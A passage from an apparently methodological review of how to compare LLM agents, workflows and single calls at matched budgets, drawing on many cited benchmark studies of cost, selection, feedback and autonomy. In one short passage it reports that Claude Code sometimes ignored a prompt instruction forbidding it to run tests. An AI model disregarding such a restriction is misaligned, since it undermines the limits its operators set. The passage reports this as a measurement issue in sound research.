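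To find out whether the agent's way of working helps, an experimenter must therefore compare it with another method that also uses 50 calls, such as 50 separate attempts or ten runs of a five-step workflow. This is a *matched budget*, which gives each arm the same amount of a stated resource. Matching budgets can change a result considerably. When Xie and colleagues pooled the tests from four single calls, their test-writing agent lost about half its lead. But the agent isn't always the expensive arm. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the long prompt cost three times as much per bug as the agent.

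### What to count

An experimenter can match at least five resources, and each suits some arms better than others.

| Unit | What it ignores | Arms it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The amount of work in each attempt | Agents and elaborate pipelines |
| Tokens | Price differences between kinds of token | Single calls, because an agent resends its history at every step |
| Dollars | Changes in price over time | Arms that reuse cached text or run on a cheap model |
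| Evaluator calls (tests of a candidate solution) | Reasoning between tests | Arms that think at length before each test |
| Wall-clock time | The number of calls running side by side | Repeated sampling, because samples can run in parallel |

Attempts are the easiest to count, but one attempt can use many more tokens than another. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) measures this for evolutionary search, in which the model sees earlier programs and tries to improve on them. Each new program uses 4.7 to 7.2 times as many tokens as one sampled from scratch. Counting model calls hardly helps, since an evolutionary call still uses 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as a sampling call. On average, evolutionary search did 8.5 per cent better than sampling with equal numbers of programs, 8.3 per cent better with equal calls and 6.9 per cent better with equal tokens.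 On one task, matching tokens turned its 2 per cent lead into a 1 per cent deficit.

Systems that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) compared Vesper, a system built on coding agents, with OpenEvolve, a pipeline of separate model calls. At equal tokens, Vesper cost about 3.7 times as much, because its tokens averaged $9.77 per million and OpenEvolve's averaged $2.68. The researchers then raised OpenEvolve's allowance to 146 million tokens, so that each system cost about $392. Vesper still did better, so higher spending doesn't explain its advantage. But the two systems appear to have run on different models, which may explain part of it.

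Caching adds another complication. An agent loop resends its whole history with every call, and providers charge much less for text that repeats the start of a recent prompt. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each later step, for 50 calls in all. It sends 1.725 million input tokens, but only 59,000 of them are new. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the bill equals that for about 226,000 ordinary tokens. Now suppose that a single call uses the same 10,000-token prompt, and ignore the cost of output. The agent's run is then worth:

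- 172 single calls, if the experimenter matches tokens;
- 22 single calls, if the experimenter matches dollars and the single calls get no caching discount;
- 216 single calls, if the experimenter matches dollars and the single calls share a cached prompt.

Experimenters should therefore log new input, cached input, output and reasoning tokens separately, so that readers can apply their own prices. They can also check whether their conclusions depend on the caching discount, as *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) did for agents that could act only by running code. When every token was charged at the uncached price, the direction of the cost difference stayed the same in three of the four combinations of task set and agent. The paper treats the fourth result as only suggestive.

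Reasoning models also produce text that users may not see. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 10,000 thinking tokens per question. The provider's interface reported an average of 1,687, but the visible thoughts contained only about 359, estimated from their word count. Tran and Kiela call the reported count inflated. They also suggest that it may include reasoning the provider does not display, in which case it is the better measure of computation. They could not verify either count, so they matched the budgets they requested, which the provider treats as a guide rather than a hard limit. Researchers who run an open model on their own server can avoid this problem by counting every token themselves.

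Sometimes running the model costs less than testing what it produces. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied systems that design harnesses for other models. They limited the number of tests because testing one design typically costs between 1 and 10 dollars. For machine-learning competitions, they gave each arm 24 hours on the same hardware. Arms with the same dollar budget can still take very different amounts of time. On mathematical problems, with 20 dollars each, simple sampling methods took one to three hours per problem, while an evolutionary pipeline took about ten because it had to wait for earlier results.

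A developer should usually give each arm the same amount of whichever resource will run out first in real use. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues recommend that developers choosing a product measure cost in dollars, and warn against substitutes. Mistral, for example, compared models by number of active parameters, which made its Mixtral 8x7B look about as cheap as Llama 2 13B, although one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral. For scientific comparisons between models, Kapoor and colleagues prefer a measure that doesn't change with prices.

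### Plotting score against cost

As with tuning effort, comparing arms at a single budget can mislead, because arms improve at different rates as the budget grows. A workflow might lead at 10 cents per task and trail at a dollar. It is therefore better to run each arm at several budgets and plot score against cost.

With repeated sampling, an experimenter can draw 50 samples once and use them to estimate the score at every smaller number of samples. An agent needs fresh runs at each budget, because one told it has ten steps may plan differently from an agent that the harness cuts off after ten without warning.

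When each arm has only one natural cost, it appears on the plot as a single point. An arm is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other arm is at least as good on both score and cost and better on at least one. Fu and colleagues' comparison of one GPT-4.1 agent with six multi-agent workflows can be read this way.

| System | Tokens per question (single agent = 1) | Accuracy (%) | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
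| CAMEL | 0.33 | 68.6 | Yes |
| Jarvis | 0.36 | 69.3 | Yes |
| AutoGen | 0.49 | 67.9 | No |
| Single agent | 1.00 | 76.7 | Yes |
| EvoAgent | 1.27 | 79.7 | Yes |
| LLM-Debate | 1.39 | 74.7 | No |
| ChatEval | 4.34 | 74.9 | No |

Jarvis had poor accuracy, but it used about a third of the single agent's tokens, so at equal tokens it could have tried each question two or three times. EvoAgent used only modestly more tokens than the single agent in the earlier comparison, but on GAIA it used 3.4 times as many and scored about a point lower.

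With newer models, score and cost can both vary widely with the effort setting. On *SLR-Eval* (2026), a software design benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.447 out of 1 at maximum effort. At a lower setting, it scored 0.274 and cost 47 cents per task, about a tenth as much. A workflow could therefore make about ten calls at the lower setting for the price of one at the maximum, an option that comparing the two arms at the same setting would miss.

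*AgentBalance* (2025) summarises a curve by the score at four fixed budgets and the area under it, separately for token cost and delay. The area depends on the range of budgets, so an experimenter should choose the range before seeing the results.

Tuning also costs money, and Kapoor and colleagues separate this one-time fixed cost from the variable cost of each run. They tuned a system that looks up documents to answer questions by searching for prompts that were both accurate and short. With GPT-3.5, this cut the variable cost by 53 per cent at about the same accuracy. The total cost, including tuning, fell below that of the standard method after 1,350 tasks, so a developer with fewer tasks would have spent less without the search.

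### The selector problem

The 92 per cent in the opening example is pass@50, but the developer can submit only one patch, and a random choice brings the success rate back to 5 per cent. If s is the probability that a selection rule picks a working patch when there is one, then for that bug

usable success rate = s × pass@k.

Repeated sampling scored with a perfect checker therefore gives an upper bound on what sampling can achieve. Users could deploy that setup only if they had the same checker. If they won't, the experimenter should add a selector that would be available in real use, such as the project's existing tests, a majority vote or a model that compares the candidates, and count the selection toward the sampling arm's budget.

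Some tasks have perfect checkers. In one of the mathematical problems that Gideoni and colleagues used, the goal is to pack circles into a square, and a short program can verify that the circles fit and add up their radii. The user can run this program to identify the best sample, and the agent should have the same program.

More often the selector is another model. *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs a team of agents for each task, tries several designs and keeps the one whose result a language model judges best. The system fixed 63.8 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the model as judge, and 66.9 per cent when it was given the true results instead. Using an imperfect judge lowered the score by only about three points here, but an experimenter can't assume in advance that the loss will be so small.

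Picking the best of many tuned versions can also reward luck rather than quality. Gideoni and colleagues had several search methods design harnesses for competition mathematics, each choosing from dozens of designs on small sets of questions. The winning designs scored over 10 points lower on the test questions than during the search. The researchers' hand-designed majority vote also scored lower, probably because the test was harder, but only by about 5 points.

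### Early tests of repair and retrying

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made an early comparison of this kind. In self-repair, the model writes a program, sees which test it fails, explains the failure and writes a corrected version. The researchers counted every program, whether a first draft or a repair. If the model writes n drafts and r repairs of each, the budget is

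n + nr

programs, and the rival arm gets the same number of independent samples.

On APPS, a set of Python programming problems, GPT-4 did best with many drafts and few repairs of each. Ten drafts with one repair each, up to 20 programs, had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent samples. Two drafts with ten repairs each, up to 22 programs, had 0.97 times the pass rate of independent sampling. The gains were larger on hard problems, reaching 34 per cent for GPT-3.5 at competition level. Counting programs leaves out the tokens spent on explanations, so Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis counting tokens and found the same overall trends.

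They suspected that the model's explanations were the weak point. When human programmers explained the failures instead, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3 to 52.6 per cent. The 2023 result is therefore weaker evidence about current models, which may diagnose their own errors much better. Both arms could also run the full set of tests that decided the score, so both pass rates are upper bounds. A developer with only a few example tests would get less from either method, and the ranking might differ.

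Kapoor and colleagues included dollar cost in the comparison. They reran three well-known agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Reflexion has the model reflect on its errors, LDB debugs the code, and LATS searches through alternative solutions. They also added some very simple baselines. "Retry" calls the model up to five times until a program passes the example tests in the problem description. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, so later attempts vary more.

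Warming was about as accurate as the best agent, with no significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50 per cent more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The baselines avoid the selector problem because they used only tests that a real user would have. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that researchers had credited planning and reflection with gains that might have come from extra attempts. They left open whether these methods would help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

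A third baseline, "escalation", starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. It was more accurate than one version of LDB at less than half the cost. Escalation is a sensible product design, but a same-model comparison should exclude it because it changes the model.

### Later results on harder tasks

Later work moved to harder problems and made costs easier to record. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*'s software, for example, automatically logs tokens and costs for any agent researchers connect to it. The matched comparisons have not all favoured the same arm.

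In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026), repeated sampling outperformed SWE-agent on self-contained competition programming problems. It did so at equal dollar cost and at equal numbers of calls, across models and difficulty levels, because the agent often spent its budget on unproductive refinements. But SWE-agent was designed to repair repositories, and may not represent agents well here even with adapted prompts. Developers also need a way to identify the correct program among the samples to benefit from this result. The researchers make no claim about ordinary software engineering, where a model has to explore before it can write a useful patch.

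Gideoni and colleagues compared simple sampling with evolutionary pipelines, which have produced new mathematical results. Their simplest baseline samples many programs independently and keeps the best. Their sequential baseline also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring better ones. The evolutionary pipeline, ShinkaEvolve, has tens of settings for choosing and combining programs. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models to find good bounds on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem.

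ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and sequential sampling all tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling five to two and lost to sequential sampling four to three. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so the experiment shows that simple sampling is competitive at this budget but not that it is better. The models also differed slightly, because ShinkaEvolve mixed two cheaper Gemini versions with the one the sampling methods used.

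Differences in prompts can also affect results when budgets are equal. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its developers' published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On another problem, a better mathematical formulation helped every method more than switching methods did. Code sets the order of steps in all of these methods, so the study provides evidence about elaborate search but no direct evidence about autonomy.

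Hu and colleagues report the opposite result for their own system, where extra structure beat extra attempts. Their matched comparison on SWE-bench Verified used SWE-agent as the single agent.

| Model | Method | Tokens | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 2.3 million | 33.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent in a longer loop | 29 million | 33.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of 6 runs, chosen by a model | 24 million | 37.0 |
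| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of 10 runs, chosen by a model | 40 million | 37.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EvoMAS | 29 million | 42.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent in a longer loop | 31 million | 71.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | EvoMAS | 31 million | 79.1 |

The longer loop is a weak baseline because it used almost 27 million extra tokens without fixing any more bugs. Best-of-10 is a better one, and EvoMAS beat it by 4.9 points with fewer tokens. Hu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the structure of the teams, not the amount of computation.

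They built EvoMAS, however, and it had advantages the table doesn't show. By default, the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet designs the teams. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed them instead, in a test with several models as workers, the score fell from 63.8 to 56.4 per cent. EvoMAS also carries successful designs from one bug to the next, while the other methods start from scratch each time. Ten runs of 2.3 million tokens add up to only 23 million, so choosing among them presumably used most of the other 17 million. A selector that used fewer tokens would have left room for more runs.

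The Claude 4.5 Sonnet comparison avoids one of these problems, because the same model designed the teams and did the work. But it compared EvoMAS only with the longer loop. There is therefore good evidence that EvoMAS uses tokens better than a loop does, but weaker evidence that it beats repeated runs with a well-chosen selector.

Hu and colleagues also plotted scores against tokens used for BBEH-Mini, a set of reasoning puzzles. The single agent levelled off near 29 per cent even with a million tokens. Majority voting peaked at around 360,000 tokens and then declined, while EvoMAS kept improving and reached 44.5 per cent.

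Matching budgets can also narrow a gap without closing it. In *CodeTeam*, Wang et al. (2026) gave a single agent the same computing time as their team of agents to write whole code repositories. The team passed 48.25 per cent of the tests and the single agent 45.80 per cent, a smaller gap than before matching. Neither completed any repository in 520 attempts, so the team's lead comes entirely from partly completed repositories.

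### One agent or several

Comparisons between single agents and teams have the same problem, because a team usually makes more calls. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations, divided among a team's members, but did not equalise tokens. Coordination overhead, their measure of a team's extra work relative to a single agent, ranged from 58 per cent for teams whose members never communicate to 515 per cent for the most connected teams.

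With equal budgets, teams did much better than a single agent on financial analysis, where members can research filings and news in parallel. They did much worse on sequential planning. Those tasks come from the game Minecraft, where crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, and dividing the steps mostly adds messages between agents. Teams also tended not to help when a single agent could already solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks.

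In the latest version of the study, a statistical model based on such properties picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations. It explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores, so it is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting their scores. The results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench come from 20 tasks each, too few to detect moderate differences.

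Tran and Kiela gave each system the same limit on thinking tokens for questions that require combining several facts. Their "single agent" makes one call without tools, and their main multi-agent system follows planned steps in a set order. In practice, the study compares a single call with workflows.

Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that agents in a team send each other messages M that they compute from the full context C. If Y is the right answer, the *data processing inequality* from information theory gives

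I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of the full context can therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models aren't ideal readers, though, and may overlook a fact in a long or confusing context that a good summary would have kept.

The results fit both parts of this argument. At a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single call averaged 41.8 per cent and the best workflow averaged 38.8 per cent across four models and two sets of questions. At 10,000 tokens the two were almost level, at 42.6 and 42.3 per cent. When the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the context with random tokens, the sequential workflow did better than the single call. The workflows were also ahead at a limit of 100 tokens, but the models could hardly reason with so few.

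Configurations with the same token limit may use different numbers of tokens. On the harder set of questions, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.8 per cent in a debate between several copies and 42.8 per cent in a single call. The reported number of thinking tokens was 6,615 for the debate and 1,522 for the single call. At a limit of 5,000, prompting the model to consider several interpretations before answering raised the single-call score from 41.9 to 45.5 per cent. Some of the debate's advantage may therefore have come from using more of the available tokens.

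### Re-tuning a baseline to use the extra tokens

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, used a method that gives the arm that uses fewer tokens a practical way to use more. The task is to work out the value-added tax (VAT) on a sale, often between countries. This takes five decisions, such as whose tax rules apply and whether the customer must account for the tax. A rule engine supplies the correct answers for 40 invented cases. An autonomous agent got 75.5 per cent of the cases right with an average of 11,899 tokens, while a system with two specialised workers got 83.0 per cent right with 14,590. Code passes each case to the two workers in a set order, so the more accurate system is close to a fixed workflow.

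To test whether the extra tokens explained its lead, Santos proceeded as follows:

1. Name the workflow to match before seeing the main results.
2. Measure the average number of tokens it uses per case.
3. Re-tune the agent's prompt on eight separate cases until its token use is within 10 per cent of that average. Santos added a longer description of the agent's role, three worked examples and an instruction to use a scratchpad.
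4. Freeze the prompt, run the agent five times on each of the 40 test cases and report the tokens it actually uses, without tuning again.

The re-tuned agent used 13,230 tokens, 9.3 per cent below the target, and got 76.5 per cent of cases right. The extra tokens reduced the workflow's lead only from 7.5 to 6.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the remaining lead is −2.5 to 16.5 points.

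Santos had decided beforehand to describe the lead as consistent with a budget explanation if the interval contained zero. This rule guards against overclaiming, but the data give that explanation little support, because 11 per cent more tokens barely improved the agent's results. The interval is wide mainly because there were only 40 cases. After matching, the workflow could still retry one faulty decision, whereas the agent had to redo the whole case.

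A longer prompt was a reasonable use of the money here because the agent's budget did not cover a second run. When one arm uses ten times as many tokens as another, lengthening the prompt is not a useful way to spend the difference. The experimenter can then try several runs with a vote, a longer thinking allowance, and a second call that checks the answer on the development tasks, and use whichever works best as the matched baseline.

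## Does the gain come from feedback or from letting the model choose its steps?

When an agent beats a single call at equal cost, the gain could come from seeing results, such as a failed test, or from deciding what to do next. The agent that wrote tests for contest programs, for example, had both advantages over the single call. A developer who knows which one matters can better judge how much autonomy a job needs, because ordinary code can supply feedback without giving the model control over the steps.

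### Four arms instead of two

To separate the two advantages, an experimenter can vary them independently, which takes four arms. For the login bug, they might look like this:

| | Code sets the steps | The model chooses the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **No feedback** | A script supplies the login code. The model explains the fault, writes a patch and rereads it once. Nothing runs. | The model gets the same files. It decides whether to plan, draft, compare two patches or reread, and when to submit. Nothing runs. |
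| **Feedback** | The model writes a patch. The script runs the login tests, puts the output into the next prompt and asks for a correction, up to three times. | The model decides which tests to run and when, reads the output and picks its next step. |

The arm with feedback and fixed steps needs only a short program, and the self-repair experiments used much the same setup. The model gets the same information from a given test run as an agent would, but it can't choose what to do next.

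Write S(f, c) for an arm's score, where f is 1 if the model gets feedback and c is 1 if it chooses its steps. Suppose the arms fix 50 per cent of bugs with neither advantage, 62 with feedback alone, 51 with choice alone and 68 with both. These invented figures give the following contrasts:

| Contrast | What it estimates | Points |
|---|---|---|
| S(1,0) − S(0,0) | Value of feedback when code sets the steps | 12 |
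| S(1,1) − S(0,1) | Value of feedback when the model chooses | 17 |
| S(0,1) − S(0,0) | Value of choice without feedback | 1 |
| S(1,1) − S(1,0) | Value of choice with feedback | 6 |
| S(1,1) − S(1,0) − S(0,1) + S(0,0) | Interaction | 5 |

The agent leads the most restricted arm by 18 points. Feedback accounts for 12 of them if the experimenter adds it first and 17 if choice comes first, so its share depends on the order. The 5-point difference is the interaction between feedback and choice. It is positive, as one would expect if choosing the next step is more useful when there is new information to act on. A developer deciding whether to replace a test-running workflow with an agent needs only S(1,1) − S(1,0), which is 6 points. The interaction combines four scores instead of two, so if their errors are independent, detecting it takes about twice as many tasks as detecting a simple gap of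 the same size.

The arm with choice but no feedback is hard to build because most of an agent's choices are about what to look at, and looking produces feedback. An experimenter can give the model all the files at the start and let it organise its own thinking, but a modern reasoning model already does that within a single call. The model could instead list all its actions before any of them runs, although few developers would build such a system. The most practical option is to withhold only one kind of feedback, such as test results, but this measures only the value of that feedback.

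### Repairing bugs without running code

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent loop the same and changes only whether the agent may run code. The paper points out that a comparison with Agentless can't settle this question because Agentless removes both the loop and repeated execution.

The study began with 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench bugs. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, with averages of 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent and 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands. These records show that agents test often, but they don't show whether testing helps.

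The researchers then ran three agents on 200 bugs, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark. In the restricted arm, they instructed the agent in the prompt not to run tests or project scripts, and the software the project depends on was missing. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed.

| Agent and bugs | Running code prohibited | No restriction |
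|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5), Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2), Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B), Lite | 7 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 14 |

Running code added 1.25 points on average for the two commercial agents, but none of the six differences was significant. Without running code, Claude Code used 56 to 62 per cent fewer tokens and took about half the time, while Codex saved much less.

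Each row covers just 100 bugs, and only Codex on Verified passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. Pooling the four commercial rows as if they were independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about −1.7 to 4.2 points for the benefit of running code. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because both agents worked on the same bugs. A large benefit on bugs like these is unlikely, but a benefit of 3 or 4 points is quite possible.

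The prohibition was also incomplete, because Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction. It still got a usable test result about 0.4 times per bug on average, compared with about 5 times without the restriction. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified test with the commands themselves blocked, and Claude Code fixed 63 bugs, four fewer than with full access.

Two further arms set a limit of one or three test runs, but only in the prompt. OpenCode did best with a limit of one, fixing 14 and 17 per cent of the bugs in the two sets. The researchers attribute this to a single well-chosen run, but by their own counts OpenCode attempted 11 to 13 test runs per bug in that arm, about as many as with no limit. The wording of the prompt, or chance, is a more likely explanation.

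Test results may have helped so little partly because more than half of the commercial agents' attempts needed only one edit, whether or not the agents were allowed to run code. The feedback was also often misleading, because the agents' own tests missed what the official tests checked. When these agents tested a patch and still failed, their own tests had passed at least once in 81 per cent of cases for Claude Code and 100 per cent for Codex.

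Lin and colleagues also say their data refute the idea that running code helps more on complex bugs. Among bugs whose fixes involved at least four separate changes, Claude Code fixed 46 per cent without running code and 23 per cent with it. But there were only 13 such bugs, so it fixed six without running code and three with it, which is far too few to refute the idea.

Memory may explain some of the results, since a model that saw a bug's fix in training has less need to test. As a check, the researchers point to OpenCode, whose model finished training before SWE-bench Verified was released. The check is weak because Verified was selected from an older set of public bugs, which the model may have seen in training. OpenCode also fixes only about a tenth of the bugs, so its success rate has little room to fall.

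Of the four arms in the grid, the study compares the two in which the model chooses its steps, one with more feedback and one with less. The restricted agents could still search the repository and read any file. They did not get the results of running code, which seem to matter little when a bug report and the source code already explain the fault. Test results should matter more when the key facts appear only at run time, as with slow programs that need profiling. Repairing MATLAB translations, which have many syntax errors, may be another such case.

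### Testing often and testing usefully

Agents also write new tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this habit in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, first by looking for patterns in existing records and then by changing the instructions to see what happened. These two methods are easy to confuse.

The records cover six models on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, all in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4 per cent of the bugs and fixed 71.8 per cent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6 per cent and fixed 63.4 per cent. The models differ in many other ways, so writing tests may not be the reason Kimi K2 Thinking fixed fewer bugs. Agents that wrote tests also ran them more often on unsolved bugs (6.45 times per bug) than on solved ones (4.82), but a hard bug can cause both the extra testing and the failure.

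For the intervention, the researchers told two models to write at least one new test file and told two others to write none. They then compared each model with its own earlier run on the same bugs.

| Model | Instruction | Bugs on which behaviour changed as intended | Change in bugs fixed (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | −5 |
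| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | −13 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | −9 |

None of the changes is significant. When told to write no tests, Kimi used 49 per cent fewer input tokens and DeepSeek used 33 per cent fewer. But the interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, and Chen and colleagues say the results don't establish equal effectiveness.

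Tests that a model chooses to write may help slightly. On the 373 bugs where DeepSeek stopped writing them, it fixed 21 fewer than before, though gains on other bugs partly offset this loss. This is weak evidence because DeepSeek's own behaviour determined which bugs fell into that group. GPT-5.2's total did not change because it gained 27 fixes and lost 27 others. Each condition ran once, so ordinary variation between runs could have produced many of these changes.

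This experiment changes less of the feedback than the one by Lin and colleagues, because agents told to write no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code. Some of the earlier runs also used different versions of the harness or a different provider. Together, the two studies suggest that strong models fixing familiar kinds of bugs benefit less from testing than their testing habits imply, but neither study includes an arm with fixed steps.

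### When choice and feedback arrive together

In *FlowSteer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to build a workflow for each question from ready-made steps such as planning, coding and verification. GPT-4o-mini carries out the steps. Qwen3-8B adds or changes one step at a time and receives the result before its next edit. This looks at first like a test of letting the model choose its steps. The table gives average scores on twelve datasets of mathematics, coding and factual questions.

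| Arm | Who chooses the steps | Can the workflow change in response to results? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph | The programmer | No | 63.08 |
| Template choice | A model, from a set list | No | 63.53 |
| FlowSteer without one training reward | The designer model | Yes | 64.21 |
| Full FlowSteer | The designer model | Yes | 72.37 |

The rise in scores across the first three rows may not come from giving the model more choice. The workflow in the third row could also change in response to results, so its lead may come from feedback. That lead is only about one point, which could easily be chance with 1,438 questions. The template scores also match the paper's scores for Router-R1, a separately trained system, on every dataset, so the rows differ in training as well.

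The largest jump, eight points, is between the last two rows. The designer has the same freedom and feedback in both, but in only one of them did training reward it for including a branch, a loop or parallel steps. Training the designer to use its freedom therefore made more difference than giving it that freedom.

Another version of FlowSteer comes close to the hard-to-build arm, in which the designer has choice but no feedback. It writes the complete workflow for each question before running any of it. On the eight mathematics and coding datasets, it averages 61.4 per cent, compared with 61.9 for the fixed graph and 72.2 for the full method. Choice alone added nothing over the fixed graph, but choice with feedback added about ten points. Without an arm that has fixed steps and feedback, we cannot tell whether choice and feedback interact strongly or feedback alone produces the gain.

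The comparison has other weaknesses. A designer trained to make one edit at a time may be poor at writing a whole workflow at once. A workflow can also contain a step that runs tests, so the model carrying out the workflow may get feedback even when the designer doesn't.

Similar systems often add feedback and let the model choose its steps at the same time. *DyFlow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a designer that plans one stage, reads the intermediate results and errors, and then decides whether to continue, revise, go back or stop. The paper contrasts this with earlier systems that settle the whole workflow before it runs. Adding a fixed "test, then revise" rule to one of those earlier systems would supply the missing comparison, a system that gets feedback but doesn't choose its steps.

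### Letting a model rewrite a running program

*ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying choice alone. Its agent writes a short program that makes a series of tool calls, such as reading a folder of student records. The harness pauses the program before a tool call so that a reviewer, which uses the same underlying model, can step in. Depending on the arm, the reviewer can only let the program continue, can also edit the inputs of the next call, or can also replace the rest of the program. Every arm starts from the same program, and the two reviewers that can make changes see the same kind of record of what has happened so far.

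The table gives the number of tasks completed. "Fast" and "reasoning" refer to how long the reviewer thinks.

| Tasks | Continue only | Edit next inputs | Replace the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 file tasks, reasoning reviewer (3 runs) | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| 20 file tasks, fast reviewer (4 runs) | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |
| 87 household tasks in a text-based world | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| 134 household tasks from four other scenes | 134 | 134 | 127 |
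| 585 tasks with everyday apps | 414 | 413 | 416 |

On the file tasks, more control helped a careful reviewer and sometimes hurt a hasty one. Extra thinking alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because reasoning reviewers that could edit only the inputs completed 13 or 14 of the 20 tasks. With so few tasks, the intervals are very wide. On the much larger set of app tasks, reviewers did about equally well under all three permissions, even though those allowed to replace the program could also make extra requests.

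One task shows how the wider permission can help. The program read 75 student records one at a time and hit the limit of 100 calls. A fast reviewer replaced the loop with a batch read and finished in 42 calls, and a reasoning reviewer needed only 10. Editing the next input could also allow a batch read if the pending call already accepted a list of files.

Because the reviewer was free to rewrite the program, it could also interrupt its own repairs. Ning and colleagues examined two failed runs of a task that sorts files by date, in which the reviewer kept replacing the program. When they replayed each replacement without further interference, 49 of the 71 in one run and 46 of the 62 in the other completed the task. They also tested protecting a new program from review for a few calls. On 20 fresh programs, this cut the model's output by 19.4 per cent, but the number of completed tasks fell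 from 14 to 13 because the protection blocked a useful later repair.

Review can greatly increase token use. On the 87 household tasks, runs with reasoning reviewers that had full permission completed two more tasks than runs without review, but used about 30 times as many output tokens.

The researchers also ran a small test of feedback with control held fixed. The reviewer could replace the program once in both arms, but it could see the latest results and the current values of the program's variables in only one. The agent completed 12 of 17 cases in each arm. The reviewer replaced the program nine times when it could see the results and three times when it could not, so feedback changed its behaviour without raising the number of completed cases. But 17 cases could reveal only a very large effect, and the agent's ordinary planner could still read the results later in both arms.

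In the "continue only" arm, the agent reads the results and plans freely again whenever a program ends, so this arm is not a fixed workflow either. *ControlScope* therefore measures the value of letting the agent step in before a program finishes, which is a narrower freedom than choosing every step.

### Which decisions are worth handing over

Choosing steps involves several decisions, and autonomy may help with some and not others. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three such decisions in evolutionary search: directing the search, building the next candidate program and judging its quality. In the researchers' system, EvoTrias, a coding agent builds freely, rules in code direct most of the search, and a private evaluator judges the candidates. The researchers work at Huawei's Taylor Lab and are testing their own product, and their main conclusion is that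 autonomy should be divided the way EvoTrias divides it.

The most direct experiment varied what directed the search. In one arm, EvoTrias's rules determined which earlier program to build on, which lessons to keep and when to change direction. In the other, the coding agent that built each candidate made these choices with access to the full history. Both arms used the same agent, model, evaluator and budget. On a signal-filtering task, the average score was 0.760 with the rules and 0.639 with the self-directing agent. On a circle-packing problem that both arms had nearly solved, the scores were 2.6340 with the rules and 2.6253 with the self-directing agent. The self-directing agent also used 19 to 28 per cent more tokens.

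Each arm had only three runs, but the gap on the filtering task is much larger than the variation between EvoTrias's own runs. The cause of the gap is less clear. The self-directing agent had to direct the search as well as build, and it had to reread a history that grew with every round, while the agent in the other arm received a short selection. An arm in which a separate model directs the search and gives the builder a short brief would show whether the self-directing agent made poor choices or had too much to read.

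The evidence for autonomy in building is weaker. EvoTrias improved a solver inside OR-Tools, an optimisation library of about 680,000 lines, by 13.2 per cent on 300 test problems. Ai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a single call could not do this because the code is far too long for one prompt. But they did not test a single call, and a workflow could first search for the relevant files. They did test the same agent refining its own patch for 50 rounds, which gained 4.6 per cent. EvoTrias's larger gain is again evidence for outside direction.

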